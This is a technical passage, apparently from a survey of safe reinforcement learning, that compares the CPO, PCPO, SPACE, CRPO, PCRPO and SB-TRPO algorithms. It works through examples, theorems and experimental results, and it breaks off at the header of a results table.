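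This also removes two settings required by the primal-dual method, the multiplier's starting value and its learning rate. However, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CPO as more complex to implement than PPO-Lagrangian. Most of that complexity comes from the two procedures described next.

### Conjugate gradients

The formulas use $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}a$. The humanoid policy in the 2017 experiments has about 9,000 parameters, so its Fisher matrix has about 81 million entries, and for larger networks the matrix is impossible to store. CPO therefore borrows the conjugate gradient method from TRPO. To find $x = H^{-1}g$, the method starts from zero and improves the estimate in steps, choosing each search direction so that it does not undo earlier progress. Each step requires only the product of $H$ with one vector. Software can compute that product without forming $H$,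 by differentiating the average KL divergence, taking the dot product of the result with the vector, and differentiating again.

Schulman and colleagues found that ten conjugate gradient steps were sufficient and that more did not speed up learning. One product with $H$ takes about as long to compute as one gradient, so ten products on the whole batch would take over 90% of the computing time for the update. They instead computed $H$ on a tenth of the data, so all ten products together take about as long as a single gradient. CPO needs two such solutions per update, one for $g$ and one for $a$. Three dot products then yield $q$, $r$ and $s$. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns, however, that the computation still grows with policy size, the number of conjugate gradient steps and batch size.

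### The line search

The solution satisfies the linear and quadratic approximations, but the actual surrogates and KL divergence can differ from them. CPO therefore evaluates the surrogates and the divergence at the proposed policy. If a condition fails, it uses a backtracking line search, which shortens the step and tries again. The current version in OmniSafe, a software library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, makes up to 15 attempts and multiplies the step by 0.8 each time. If no attempt succeeds, TRPO leaves the policy unchanged. Schulman and colleagues report that without the search, TRPO occasionally took a large step that ruined the policy.

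Suppose that in the example the surrogate cost actually changes by $\Delta\theta_1 + 0.3\,\Delta\theta_2^2$. The linear approximation is correct at the current policy but ignores the curvature. At the proposed step, $(0.2, 0.98)$, the surrogate cost rises by 0.49, well over the slack of 0.2. After one reduction the rise is 0.34, after two it is 0.25, and after three it is 0.18, which is within the slack. The final step is about half as long as the proposed one, so the predicted reward gain is also about half as large.

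If a policy is already over the limit, shortening the step can leave it infeasible. With a slack of −0.2, the full step would just reach the limit, and a step half as long would stop 0.1 above it. A strict test that required the new policy to meet the limit would reject every shorter step. OmniSafe's more lenient test lets the surrogate cost rise by at most the remaining slack, or not at all if there is none. A shortened step that lowers the cost can therefore pass even though the new policy is still infeasible.

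CPO's step enforces feasibility at each iteration, as *CSPO* (2026) describes, but only for the surrogate cost. It does not enforce feasibility for the true cost because the line search reuses the old policy's data. In the narrow-passage example, the new policy's surrogate cost was 1.76 and its true cost was 1.94, so the line search would accept it under a limit of 1.8 even though its true cost exceeds that limit.

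### Cost shaping

To allow for such errors, Achiam and colleagues add a safety margin. They replace the cost by an upper estimate,

$$C^+(s,a,s') = C(s,a,s') + \Delta(s,a,s'), \qquad \Delta \ge 0,$$

where $s'$ is the next state, and apply the limit $d$ to the total of $C^+$. Since $C^+$ is never smaller than $C$, any policy that keeps the shaped total under the limit also keeps the true total under it.

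In the experiments, the agent incurs a cost of 1 for each step in an unsafe state, and $\Delta$ is the estimated probability that it will enter an unsafe state within the next 20 steps in most tasks, or the next 5 in the simplest. A small network learns this probability during training. If the network outputs probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 on the five steps before an entry, those steps add 3 to the shaped cost. The cost therefore rises gradually as the agent approaches the unsafe state, instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at the boundary.

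The size of the margin depends on the failure predictor and on how often the agent comes near unsafe states, not on the surrogate's actual error. In the task where the ant robot gathers objects, Achiam and colleagues reduced the weight of $\Delta$ from 1 to 0.01. Too large a margin makes the policy more cautious than the limit requires.

### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for moving quickly around a large circle and incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a central band, which is five or six units wide and has no physical walls. The circle has a radius of 10 or 15, so the best feasible path cuts across it along the edges of the band. In Gather, the agent earns 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb.

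The agents were a point mass with 2 control inputs, a four-legged "ant" with 8 and a simple humanoid with 10. All three attempted Circle, but only the point mass and the ant attempted Gather. The limits were 5 or 10 in Circle and 0.1 or 0.2 in Gather. For the point mass, whose Gather episodes last 15 steps, a limit of 0.1 allows about one bomb every ten episodes. The results are averages over 5 training runs with different random seeds for the point mass and 10 for the other agents.

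Unconstrained TRPO broke the limit in every task, which confirms that the limits restricted behaviour. CPO quickly brought the cost to the limit and kept it close, almost exactly at the limit for the point mass. The primal-dual method usually ended with a feasible policy but often overshot or overcorrected during training. In Ant-Circle, it stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 instead of 0 kept the point mass feasible but greatly reduced its reward.

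Fixed penalties did worse than CPO. Achiam and colleagues trained the ant on the Circle task with TRPO, subtracting the shaped cost from the reward with a weight of 1, 5 or 50. With a weight of 1, the ant pursued reward and incurred very high costs, while with a weight of 5 it avoided costs but never learned to earn any reward. A usable weight, if one exists, lies in the narrow range between 1 and 5.

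These results are strong evidence against fixed penalties and weaker evidence against learned multipliers. The primal-dual method had the same trust region, line search and shaped cost as CPO, which makes the comparison fair in most respects. But Achiam and colleagues tried only two learning rates for its multiplier, and the method had no proportional term to damp the swings. The main cost curves show the shaped cost in every task except Point-Gather, because the limit applied to that cost. In a separate test on the ant's two tasks, shaping kept the true cost closer to the limit, though CPO nearly met the limit without shaping. In *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) revised the account of the experiments, keeping the finding that CPO did better in these tasks but adding that "the story is complicated".

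### Why the cost oscillates around the limit

On longer and harder tasks, CPO's cost tends to fluctuate around the limit instead of settling below it. In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) attribute this to noisy estimates of the cost advantages and to the constraint entering the problem only when the policy is already close to the limit.

The table for the two-parameter example shows the second cause. At any slack of 0.6 or more, CPO takes the TRPO step and the cost rises at full speed. In general, the limit has no effect on the step as long as

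$$z \ge r\sqrt{2\delta/q},$$

where the right-hand side is the cost increase that a full TRPO step would produce. CPO begins to respond one update before the predicted crossing. Even then it does not slow down in advance, because the optimal step uses up all the slack. In the example, a policy that starts with a slack of 1.4 goes to 0.8, then 0.2, then 0, and is then predicted to stay at 0.

CPO aims for the cost limit and leaves no slack, so any underestimate of the cost becomes a violation. Suppose the cost after each update differs from the prediction by a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3. If CPO aims for the limit every time, about half of the policies exceed it, and the cost regret grows by an average of 0.12 per update, or about 60 over 500 updates. A smaller trust region shrinks the steps and their errors, but it also delays the point at which the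 constraint takes effect.

More data reduces the random part of the error. The passage example contradicts the claim by Milosevic and colleagues that CPO guarantees feasibility in the limit of infinite samples, because the surrogate there was too low even with exact advantages. An error that always has the same sign is a particular problem for CPO. If every new policy's cost is 0.1 higher than predicted, CPO will stay 0.1 above the limit indefinitely, because it computes each new multiplier from a prediction that is too low by the same amount. A learned multiplier responds to the measured cost and keeps rising until the excess is gone. This difference fits Achiam's report that, in the later Safety Gym experiments, CPO satisfied the limit on the surrogate cost but exceeded it on the actual cost in nearly every task.

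## Taking the reward step first and projecting back

CPO handles the reward, the trust region and the limit in a single calculation. Projection methods first improve the reward while ignoring the limit, then move to the nearest policy that meets it. They are modelled on projected gradient descent, a standard optimisation technique that takes an ordinary gradient step and returns to the permitted set if the step has left it.

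### From gradient projection to PCPO

Rosen's related gradient projection method of 1960 corrects the direction of a step instead of its end point. Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya brought it to reinforcement learning in 2007. Their algorithm, described in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards* (2009), first identifies the active constraints, which are the ones the policy has reached or broken. It then removes from the reward gradient every component that would change an active constraint, and adds a restoration move to repair violations. With one active cost, the remaining reward direction is $g - \frac{g^\top a}{a^\top a}\,a$, where $g$ and $a$ are again the gradients of the surrogate reward and cost.

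In a task with three states and three constraints, this method met the constraints early in training and found the optimal policy. A cruder rule that followed one gradient at a time took longer to meet them and never maximised the reward. But Achiam and colleagues object that gradient projection cannot stop a policy from becoming unsafe in the first place. In the two-parameter example, the constraint is not yet active at a slack of 0.2, so the method follows $g$ unaltered, overshoots the limit by 0.4 with a step of length 1, and corrects the violation only at the next update.

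*Projected Natural Actor-Critic* (Thomas, Dabney and colleagues, 2013) takes a step along $H^{-1}g$ and then projects the parameters onto a fixed safe set. A simulated balancing robot never fell over while learning this way, but it fell four times in a typical run without projection. The method requires engineers to know the safe set in advance, which is realistic for a controller with two parameters but not for a neural network.

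### The two steps of PCPO

Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO) estimates the permitted set from data instead. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, begin each update with a plain TRPO step to an intermediate policy $\pi_{k+1/2}$. They then solve

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\min_\pi\; D(\pi, \pi_{k+1/2}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

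where $D$ is a measure of distance and $\hat J_C$ is the same surrogate cost as in CPO. The agent never runs the intermediate policy, so it does no harm if that policy breaks the limit. (The original paper prints the surrogate cost without its factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which Yang, Ji and colleagues restore in their account of PCPO. Without it, the predicted change in cost would be 100 times too small at $\gamma = 0.99$.)

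With the usual linear and quadratic approximations, both steps have closed forms. Let $z$ be the slack and $\eta = \sqrt{2\delta/(g^\top H^{-1}g)}$ the length factor of the TRPO step. The whole update is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta H^{-1}g \;-\; \max\left(0,\; \frac{\eta\, a^\top H^{-1}g - z}{a^\top M^{-1}a}\right) M^{-1}a.$$

The numerator is the amount by which the TRPO step would exceed the limit. The matrix $M$ sets the measure of distance. It is the identity for ordinary distance between parameters (L2 projection) and $H$ for KL divergence (KL projection).

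In the two-parameter example, $H$ is the identity, so the two projections coincide. With a slack of 0.2, PCPO first goes to $(0.6, 0.8)$ and then straight back to the limit at $(0.2, 0.8)$. The predicted reward gain is $3\times0.2 + 4\times0.8 = 3.8$, compared with 4.52 for CPO. PCPO's step is only 0.82 long in a trust region of radius 1, and CPO uses the remaining room to move further along the limit. The table gives other starting points.

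| Slack before the step | PCPO step | Length | PCPO reward gain | CPO reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | (0.40, 0.80) | 0.89 | 4.40 | 4.87 |
| 0.2 | (0.20, 0.80) | 0.82 | 3.80 | 4.52 |
| 0 | (0, 0.80) | 0.80 | 3.20 | 4.00 |
| −0.5 | (−0.50, 0.80) | 0.94 | 1.70 | 1.96 |
| −0.8 | (−0.80, 0.80) | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Lim and Yoo (2026) give a general formula for this shortening in *LOCU*. If the current policy is feasible, any KL projection that has an effect shortens the step. The last row shows the opposite case, where the policy is far over the limit and the projection moves it outside the trust region. CPO stays inside but gives up reward to do so.

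The two algorithms are closer than their descriptions suggest. With $q$, $r$ and $s$ as in the CPO formulas, PCPO's step under KL projection becomes

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{z}{s}\,H^{-1}a + \eta\Big(H^{-1}g - \frac{r}{s}\,H^{-1}a\Big)$$

whenever the limit binds. This is CPO's step with $\eta$ in place of $1/\lambda$. Both methods make the same move to the limit and then follow it in the same direction, and only the distance along it differs. *CSPO* presents PCPO as the simpler update, but with a single cost the formula saves little more than a square root. PCPO is simpler mainly because it has no line search and no separate recovery step.

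When there are several costs, Yang and colleagues suggest projecting onto each limit in turn. Lim and Yoo point out that the result then depends on the order. Suppose the example has a second limit, which requires the two parameter changes to add up to at most 0.8. Projecting onto the original limit first leads to $(0.1, 0.7)$, a gain of 3.1, while projecting onto the new one first leads to $(0.2, 0.5)$, a gain of 2.6. The nearest point that meets both limits is $(0.2, 0.6)$, which neither order reaches.

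### KL projection and L2 projection

The choice of distance matters once the parameters interact. Keep $a = (1,0)$, but give $H$ off-diagonal entries of 0.5:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

To remove one unit of cost, L2 projection moves the parameters by $(-1, 0)$ and KL projection moves them by $(-1, +0.5)$. The KL move is longer in parameter space but changes behaviour less, with a divergence of 0.375 instead of 0.5, because increasing the second parameter partly offsets the effect of decreasing the first on the action probabilities.

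KL projection also preserves more of the reward step here. With $g = (3,4)$ and no slack, the full update gains 3.84 under KL projection and 3.20 under L2. This happens because the TRPO step already measures distance with $H$, and a projection that uses a different measure can undo that step's gain.

Thomas and colleagues had shown how serious this can be. An algorithm that steps along $H^{-1}g$ and returns by KL projection stops at the same points as ordinary projected gradient descent. For PCPO, these are the points on the limit where $g$ is parallel to $a$, so no small move along the limit can raise the reward. With L2 projection, the algorithm stops where $H^{-1}g$ is parallel to $a$, which need not be an optimum of any kind. In their example, an algorithm of this type moves away from the optimum, and on a suitably chosen permitted set it would end at the worst point in that set.

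L2 projection has one practical advantage. It requires only $H^{-1}g$, while KL projection also requires $H^{-1}a$, which the conjugate gradient method has to approximate.

### Worst-case guarantees

Yang and colleagues prove two theorems for KL projection. If the current policy is feasible, the bounds are exactly CPO's: the new cost return exceeds the limit by at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, and the reward return falls by at most the same expression with the reward version of $\epsilon$. The proof rests on a property of convex sets: projecting a point onto such a set never takes it further from the set's members. A feasible current policy is a member, so the new policy is at least as close to it as the intermediate policy was, and therefore within $\delta$. (The argument treats the KL divergence as symmetric, which is accurate only for small steps.)

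An infeasible policy is not a member of the set, and the projection may have to travel beyond the trust region to reach it. Let $b = \max(0, J_C(\pi_k) - d)$ be the current excess. The second theorem replaces $\delta$ in both bounds by

$$\delta + \frac{b^2}{2\,a^\top H^{-1}a}.$$

The added term is the KL divergence of the shortest move that removes the excess. In the last row of the table, this term is 0.32, so the theorem's bound on the total divergence is 0.82. The actual step has a divergence of 0.64.

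The cost half of this theorem follows from the earlier bounds, but the reward half does not, because the proof leaves out the change in surrogate reward. That change can be negative when the policy has to give up reward to return to the limit. At $\gamma = 0$, the printed bound implies that the reward cannot fall. Yet in the example with a slack of −1.5, PCPO steps to $(-1.5, 0.8)$ and the predicted reward falls by 1.3.

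Yang and colleagues used $\delta = 10^{-4}$ and, in the robot tasks, $\gamma = 0.995$. With $\epsilon = 1$, the first theorem's bound on the excess over the constraint limit is about 560, so, like CPO's bound, it rules out no policy.

### Convergence and the Fisher matrix

The convergence result assumes that the permitted parameters form a closed convex set and that the reward return is smooth: its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. Under KL projection, each update from a feasible policy then satisfies

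$$J_R(\theta_{k+1}) - J_R(\theta_k) \;\ge\; \Delta\theta^\top\Big(\frac{1}{\eta}H - \frac{L}{2}I\Big)\Delta\theta.$$

The right-hand side is positive if the smallest singular value of $H$ exceeds $\eta L/2$. This requires every direction in parameter space to affect behaviour enough for the trust region to limit movement along it. But PCPO always takes a full-length reward step, so $\eta$ grows without bound as $g$ approaches zero. The condition therefore fails near an optimum inside the limit, and a fixed $\delta$ keeps the policy moving around that optimum.

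For L2 projection, the paper gives a lower bound of $(1/\eta - L/2)\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2$ if the largest singular value of $H$ is at most 1. This claim is false. Let $H$ be diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01, let $g = (1.1, 1)$ and $a = (1,1)$, and let the policy be exactly at its limit. The reward step is proportional to $(1.1, 100)$. L2 projection turns it into $(-49.45, 49.45)$, which lowers the reward even if the reward is linear. The proof does not account for $H^{-1}$ stretching some components far more than others, which can reverse the sign of their sum.

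Yang and colleagues also conclude that L2 projection requires a limited ratio between the largest and smallest singular values of $H$. Their argument equates the largest singular value of $H^{-1}$ with the smallest singular value of $H$, when it is the reciprocal of that value. The argument therefore does not show that a large ratio is harmful, although it is in practice.

Neural networks violate the assumptions in any case. The set of all policies that meet the limit is convex, because the surrogate cost is linear in the action probabilities, but the set of policies that a given network can represent is not. For example, averaging two Gaussian policies usually gives a distribution with two peaks, which no single Gaussian matches. PCPO avoids this problem by replacing the permitted set with a flat-sided one in parameter space, but then the result applies to the approximation. Networks with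 ReLU units also violate the smoothness assumption, because their gradients jump. The tanh units in the PCPO experiments have no jumps, but $L$ is unknown, so nobody can use it to choose $\delta$. Large networks also have many parameter directions that barely affect behaviour, which pushes the smallest singular value towards zero.

### The original experiments

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on four tasks. Two were Circle and Gather from the CPO experiments, each with a point mass and an ant. The other two, Grid and Bottleneck, were traffic simulations. In Grid, the agent controls traffic lights and earns reward for high throughput, but no light may stay red for more than 7 seconds in a row. In Bottleneck, the agent steers autonomous vehicles through a merge and must not slow human drivers for more than 10 seconds. The cost limit was zero in both traffic tasks, so no policy could have positive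 slack.

The PCPO paper reports that the method averaged more than 3.5 times fewer violations than earlier methods and around 15% more reward. The reduction in violations varied widely between tasks. At equal reward, PCPO had 66 times fewer violations than CPO with the point mass in Circle, 15 times fewer in Gather and 5.4 times fewer in Bottleneck. Each result comes from five runs.

The gain in reward is surprising for KL projection, because its predicted gain from a feasible policy never exceeds CPO's. L2 projection can gain more if it moves the policy out of the trust region. One possible reason is CPO's line search, which often shortens its steps. Another is the trust-region radius of $10^{-4}$, a hundredth of the usual value. This radius limits every CPO step, including those that lower the cost, but does not limit PCPO's projection. The comparison may therefore show the benefit of leaving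 the trust region after a violation more than the benefit of projection itself.

Neither projection was consistently better. L2 projection had fewer cumulative violations in every task except the two with the point mass, while KL projection gave steadier reward. In Grid, KL projection did worse than unconstrained TRPO on both cost and reward. Yang and colleagues traced this to an ill-conditioned Fisher matrix. Ten conjugate gradient iterations gave a poor estimate of $H^{-1}a$, and using twenty reduced both the error and the violations. But when they tightened the limits in the simpler tasks, only KL projection met them with high reward, and L2 projection got stuck at a poor policy in Gather. KL projection has better theoretical support, but its advantage depends on computing it accurately, which gets harder as networks grow.

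### Projecting towards a baseline policy

Starting from scratch wastes data if a teacher or a human demonstration is available, but the demonstrated behaviour may break the cost limit. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, address this with SPACE, which adds a projection to PCPO. After the reward step, SPACE projects the policy into a region around the baseline policy (the teacher or demonstrator), and then onto the cost limit. Because the cost projection comes last, the final policy meets the linearised limit even if the baseline does not.

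The region starts small and grows whenever the latest policy has a higher cost or a lower reward than the one before. Its radius, a limit on the discounted divergence from the baseline, increases by an amount proportional to $(J_C - d)^2$. The baseline guides early training and loses influence if it holds the agent back. In the Circle task, agents trained with the growing region earned 2.3 times as much reward as those trained with a fixed one.

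Across five tasks, Yang and colleagues report that SPACE had 10 times fewer violations and 40% more reward on average than competing methods. One task is a racing game in which the car may brake at most five times. The baseline policy, learned from a human player, earned very little reward, but SPACE still improved on it and met the limit. In Grid, some competitors earned more reward than SPACE, but none of those met the limit.

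The competitors that also used the baseline added closeness to it as a reward term with a weight of 1. Half of them were supposed to reduce this weight during training by the rule $w \leftarrow w^\beta$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, but that rule leaves a weight of 1 unchanged. Unless the code differed from the printed rule, none of SPACE's competitors relied less on the baseline as training went on, which may explain some of SPACE's advantage.

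## Returning to the limit after a violation

CPO and PCPO are both designed to keep the policy feasible at every update, but sampling noise and errors in the surrogate cost can cause any practical method to exceed the cost limit. The initial policy may also be infeasible.

A single update can correct a small violation but not always a large one. Let $a$ again be the gradient of the surrogate cost, and let $s = a^\top H^{-1}a$. No step inside the trust region lowers the predicted cost by more than $\sqrt{2\delta s}$. If the cost exceeds the limit by more than that, the trust region contains no feasible policy. In the two-parameter example the largest reduction is 1, so removing an excess of 1.5 takes at least two updates. Cutting $\delta$ to a quarter makes large violations less likely but doubles the number of updates needed to recover from a given one.

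### CPO's recovery step

When no feasible policy is within reach, Achiam and colleagues ignore the reward and take

$$\Delta\theta = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{a^\top H^{-1}a}}\;H^{-1}a,$$

followed by the usual line search. This step goes to the edge of the trust region in the direction that lowers the cost fastest.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" justifies the direction of the recovery step as the limit of CPO's ordinary steps. As the excess in the example grows from 0.5 to 0.9, the ordinary step turns from $(-0.5, 0.87)$ to $(-0.9, 0.44)$. At an excess of 1 it becomes $(-1, 0)$, which is the recovery step. With an excess of 1.5, CPO also steps to $(-1, 0)$, losing 3 units of reward and remaining 0.5 over the limit.

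As soon as one step can reach the limit again, CPO goes back to using all the slack, so the next error may cause another violation. C-TRPO, by Milosevic and colleagues, reshapes the trust region to contain only safe policies and also delays the return to reward steps.

### Alternating between reward and cost

Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization (CRPO; Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) uses only these two kinds of step. It estimates the current cost at each iteration. If the estimate is at most $d + \eta$, where $\eta$ is a small tolerance, CRPO takes an ordinary step to raise the reward. Otherwise it takes an ordinary step to lower the cost. If the policy breaks several limits, CRPO can work on any one of them. It needs no multiplier and no feasible starting policy, and it can use TRPO, PPO or almost any other optimiser for the steps.

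Alternating between reward steps and cost steps makes the policy zigzag around the limit. Suppose the gradients in the two-parameter example stay constant, the tolerance is zero and the slack starts at 0.2. A reward step of $(0.6, 0.8)$ uses 0.6 of slack, and a cost step of $(-1, 0)$ restores 1. The sequence repeats every eight updates, with five reward steps and three cost steps, and the policy is over the limit after three of the eight. The average reward gain is 2 per update, while CPO would gain 4 per update by moving along the limit.

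CRPO's convergence guarantee is nevertheless stronger than anything proved for CPO or PCPO. For a finite problem with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, and a policy with a separate parameter for each state-action pair, Xu and colleagues prove that after $T$ updates both the shortfall in reward and the excess cost are at most of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{|S||A|}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}\sqrt{T}}.$$

The shortfall is measured against the globally best feasible policy. The result holds with high probability for a policy drawn at random from those at which CRPO took a reward step.

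With that choice of policy, the cost bound in the theorem follows almost immediately. CRPO takes a reward step only when the estimated cost is at most $d+\eta$, so the policy's true cost exceeds $d$ by at most the tolerance $\eta$ plus the estimation error. The reward bound is harder, because the proof must show that CRPO cannot keep taking cost steps almost exclusively. Whenever CRPO takes a cost step, the current policy's cost is higher than the best feasible policy's by a margin of about $\eta$, and a small enough step moves the current policy towards the best feasible one. Either there are enough reward steps for the reward to converge, or the policies at which CRPO took them already do as well as the best feasible policy on average.

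The theorem doesn't limit the cost of the other policies, which the agent also has to run, so it concerns safe convergence and not safe exploration. The bound also shrinks slowly. With 100 states, 4 actions, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a hidden constant of 1, it falls to 1 only after 400 million updates, and each update needs roughly 400 million steps to learn its value estimates.

For a two-layer neural network of width $m$, the bound has an additional error term of order $m^{-1/8}$, so halving that error takes a network 256 times as wide. The prescribed tolerance also contains a term proportional to $m/\sqrt{T}$, so wider networks need more updates before the tolerance becomes small. Xu and colleagues compare their $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate for the excess cost with the $1/T^{1/4}$ rate in earlier theory for a Lagrangian method. At these rates, reducing the excess to a tenth takes 100 times as many updates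 with CRPO and 10,000 times as many with the Lagrangian method.

The CRPO experiments used two small control tasks, Cartpole and Acrobot, each with two limits. CRPO kept the costs almost exactly at the limits over ten runs. A Lagrangian method that used the same TRPO steps and a tuned multiplier step size both overcorrected and undercorrected, and it earned less reward. These experiments don't show how the zigzag behaves on harder problems.

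### Combining conflicting gradients

*Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) introduces PCRPO, an algorithm meant to reduce the zigzag by using a band around the limit. When the cost is above the band, PCRPO updates the policy only to lower cost. When it is below the band, PCRPO updates only to raise reward, and inside the band it does both at once.

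Let $u = -a$ be the direction that lowers the cost. If $g$ and $u$ are at most 90 degrees apart, PCRPO averages them. If they conflict, it first removes from each the part that works against the other:

$$g^+ = g - \frac{g^\top u}{u^\top u}\,u, \qquad u^+ = u - \frac{u^\top g}{g^\top g}\,g,$$

and then averages $g^+$ and $u^+$. In the example $g^+ = (0, 4)$ and $u^+ = (-0.64, 0.48)$. Their average, scaled to the edge of the trust region, is $(-0.14, 0.99)$. This step gains 3.54 units of reward and lowers the cost by 0.14, so neither aim suffers. (The practical version applies the same operation to natural gradients, $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}u$.)

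The combined step shrinks to zero when $g$ and $u$ point in exactly opposite directions. This happens at the best feasible policy when the limit binds, but it can also happen elsewhere in the band. PCRPO may therefore stall slightly above the limit, or below it with slack remaining. The monotonic-improvement theorem of Gu and colleagues does not rule this out, because it excludes exactly opposite gradients and shows improvement in the reward minus the cost, which does not depend on the limit $d$.

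Their own tests of the band are consistent with this. On a walking robot with a limit of 40, the cost converged to the boundary of a fixed ±20 band, but it reached the limit when the band shrank to zero during training. PCRPO earned more reward than CRPO at lower cost on two tasks, although training on both tasks ignored safety for the first 640,000 steps. The band also needs tuning. Gu and colleagues used ±5 for the walker, ±300 around a limit of 1,200 for a humanoid and ±0.25 around a limit of 0.5 for an ant.

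### The case for a limit of zero

Recovery matters most when the limit is zero, because any policy that ever incurs a cost is then infeasible. Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO), from December 2025, is designed for this case. The paper argues that in hard safety problems the agent must never enter an unsafe state, which is the same as requiring $J_C = 0$ if costs cannot be negative. A positive limit permits some accidents and has to be tuned. In the paper's tests, the amount of violation that allowed learning to progress was around 17 in the hardest navigation tasks, around 10 in a pushing task and well below 1 in others. It also varied with the algorithm and the network.

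The argument is convincing for collisions with people and weaker for costs such as wear, where some amount is acceptable. A limit of zero may also be unattainable, because a Gaussian policy gives every action a nonzero probability, including dangerous ones.

A zero limit also causes trouble for existing methods. The excess is never negative, so a Lagrangian multiplier can rise but never fall. The SB-TRPO paper demonstrates a different difficulty with CPO, using a decision problem that has two choices. In a version with the narrow-passage robot, each episode offers one chance to enter the passage. Entering earns a reward of 1, and driving carelessly inside incurs a cost of 1. The best zero-cost policy always enters and drives carefully.

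Suppose the robot initially enters with probability 0.5 and drives carelessly with probability 0.5. To reach zero cost in one update, it would have to stop entering or stop driving carelessly altogether. Either change gives probability zero to something the current policy sometimes does, which makes the KL divergence infinite. The trust region therefore never contains a feasible policy, and CPO takes recovery steps forever. With $\delta = 0.01$, the first step lowers the probability of carelessness to 0.40 and the probability of entering to 0.45. Entering is still somewhat risky, so every further step also makes it rarer. If the steps are very small, the robot ends up driving carefully but entering in only a third of episodes.

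This failure applies to exact updates. In practice, a batch may happen to contain no accidents, and CPO then takes a reward step. But as long as batches do contain accidents, CPO's updates still push the policy towards harmless inactivity.

### Requiring part of the achievable reduction

SB-TRPO replaces the recovery step with a weaker demand. At each update it maximises the reward within the trust region, subject to

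$$J_C(\pi) \;\le\; J_C(\pi_k) - \beta\Big(J_C(\pi_k) - \min_{\bar D(\pi') \le \delta} J_C(\pi')\Big).$$

The bracket is the largest cost reduction that the trust region allows, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that reduction that the update must achieve. At $\beta = 1$ the update must achieve the full reduction, as in CPO's recovery. At $\beta = 0.5$, the robot's first update lowers the probability of carelessness to 0.39 and raises the probability of entering to 0.54.

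For finite problems with exact updates, the cost converges to the lowest value any policy can achieve, even if that value is above zero. If $\beta$ is less than 1, the reward also converges to the best value among policies with that cost.

The proof mixes two policies by averaging the share of time each spends on every state-action pair. The mixture's reward and cost are then weighted averages of the two policies' rewards and costs, and a small enough move towards any other policy stays inside the trust region. The cost therefore cannot settle above its minimum, because a small move towards a lower-cost policy would still reduce it. Once the cost is near its minimum, moving a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards a minimum-cost policy with a higher reward satisfies the cost condition and raises the reward. The argument needs $\beta < 1$ because the mixture must keep part of the current policy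 for the KL divergence to stay finite.

### The practical step

For neural networks, SB-TRPO computes a TRPO step $\Delta_r$ and a recovery step $\Delta_c$ and mixes them:

$$\Delta\theta = (1-\mu)\,\Delta_r + \mu\,\Delta_c, \qquad \mu = \max\left(0,\; \frac{a^\top\Delta_r - \beta\,a^\top\Delta_c}{a^\top\Delta_r - a^\top\Delta_c}\right).$$

This value of $\mu$ is the smallest that achieves the required cost reduction. A line search then checks the KL divergence and shortens the step if the surrogate cost would rise.

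In the two-parameter example, let the limit be zero and the cost 1.5, with $\Delta_r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\Delta_c = (-1, 0)$. The exact step solves the safety-biased update under the usual linear and quadratic approximations.

| $\beta$ | Exact step | Reward change | Mixed step | Reward change | Excess left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (−0.25, 0.97) | +3.12 | (−0.25, 0.38) | +0.75 | 1.25 |
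| 0.5 | (−0.50, 0.87) | +1.96 | (−0.50, 0.25) | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | (−0.75, 0.66) | +0.40 | (−0.75, 0.13) | −1.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | (−1, 0) | −3.00 | (−1, 0) | −3.00 | 0.50 |

Three exact steps with $\beta = 0.5$ remove the whole excess and gain 5.9 units of reward. CPO removes the excess in two updates, but has gained only 3.0 units of reward after three. The slower recovery with $\beta = 0.5$ has a cost regret of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for CPO.

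The mixed step does much worse than the exact one because it lies on a straight line through the trust region instead of at its edge. At $\beta = 0.5$ it lowers the reward, while the exact step raises it. This is consistent with the theorem for the practical algorithm, which guarantees that a sufficiently short step lowers the cost. The theorem rules out a loss of reward only if $g^\top\Delta_c \ge 0$, meaning that the recovery step alone would not lower the reward. In the example, the recovery step alone would lower the reward by 3, so the reward guarantee does not apply.

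The condition is restrictive because safety and reward conflict in the difficult cases. The mixed step can still gain reward in some of them. Let $\cos\varphi = r/\sqrt{qs}$ measure how closely the reward and cost gradients agree in the geometry of $H$, with $q$, $r$ and $s$ as in the CPO formulas. Whenever $\mu$ is positive, the mixed step's predicted reward change is $(1-\beta-\cos\varphi)$ times the gain of the TRPO step. At the recommended $\beta = 0.75$, it gains reward if the two gradients are more than about 76 degrees apart. For the exact step, the threshold is only about 49 degrees. The exact step also has a closed form that uses the same two conjugate gradient results, so mixing saves very little computation.

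### Results on Safety Gymnasium

SB-TRPO's developers compared it with ten other methods on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. All methods had a cost limit of zero, and each trained for 20 million steps in five runs. The table gives safe reward followed by safety probability. Safe reward is the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero, and safety probability is the share of episodes with no cost.

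| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
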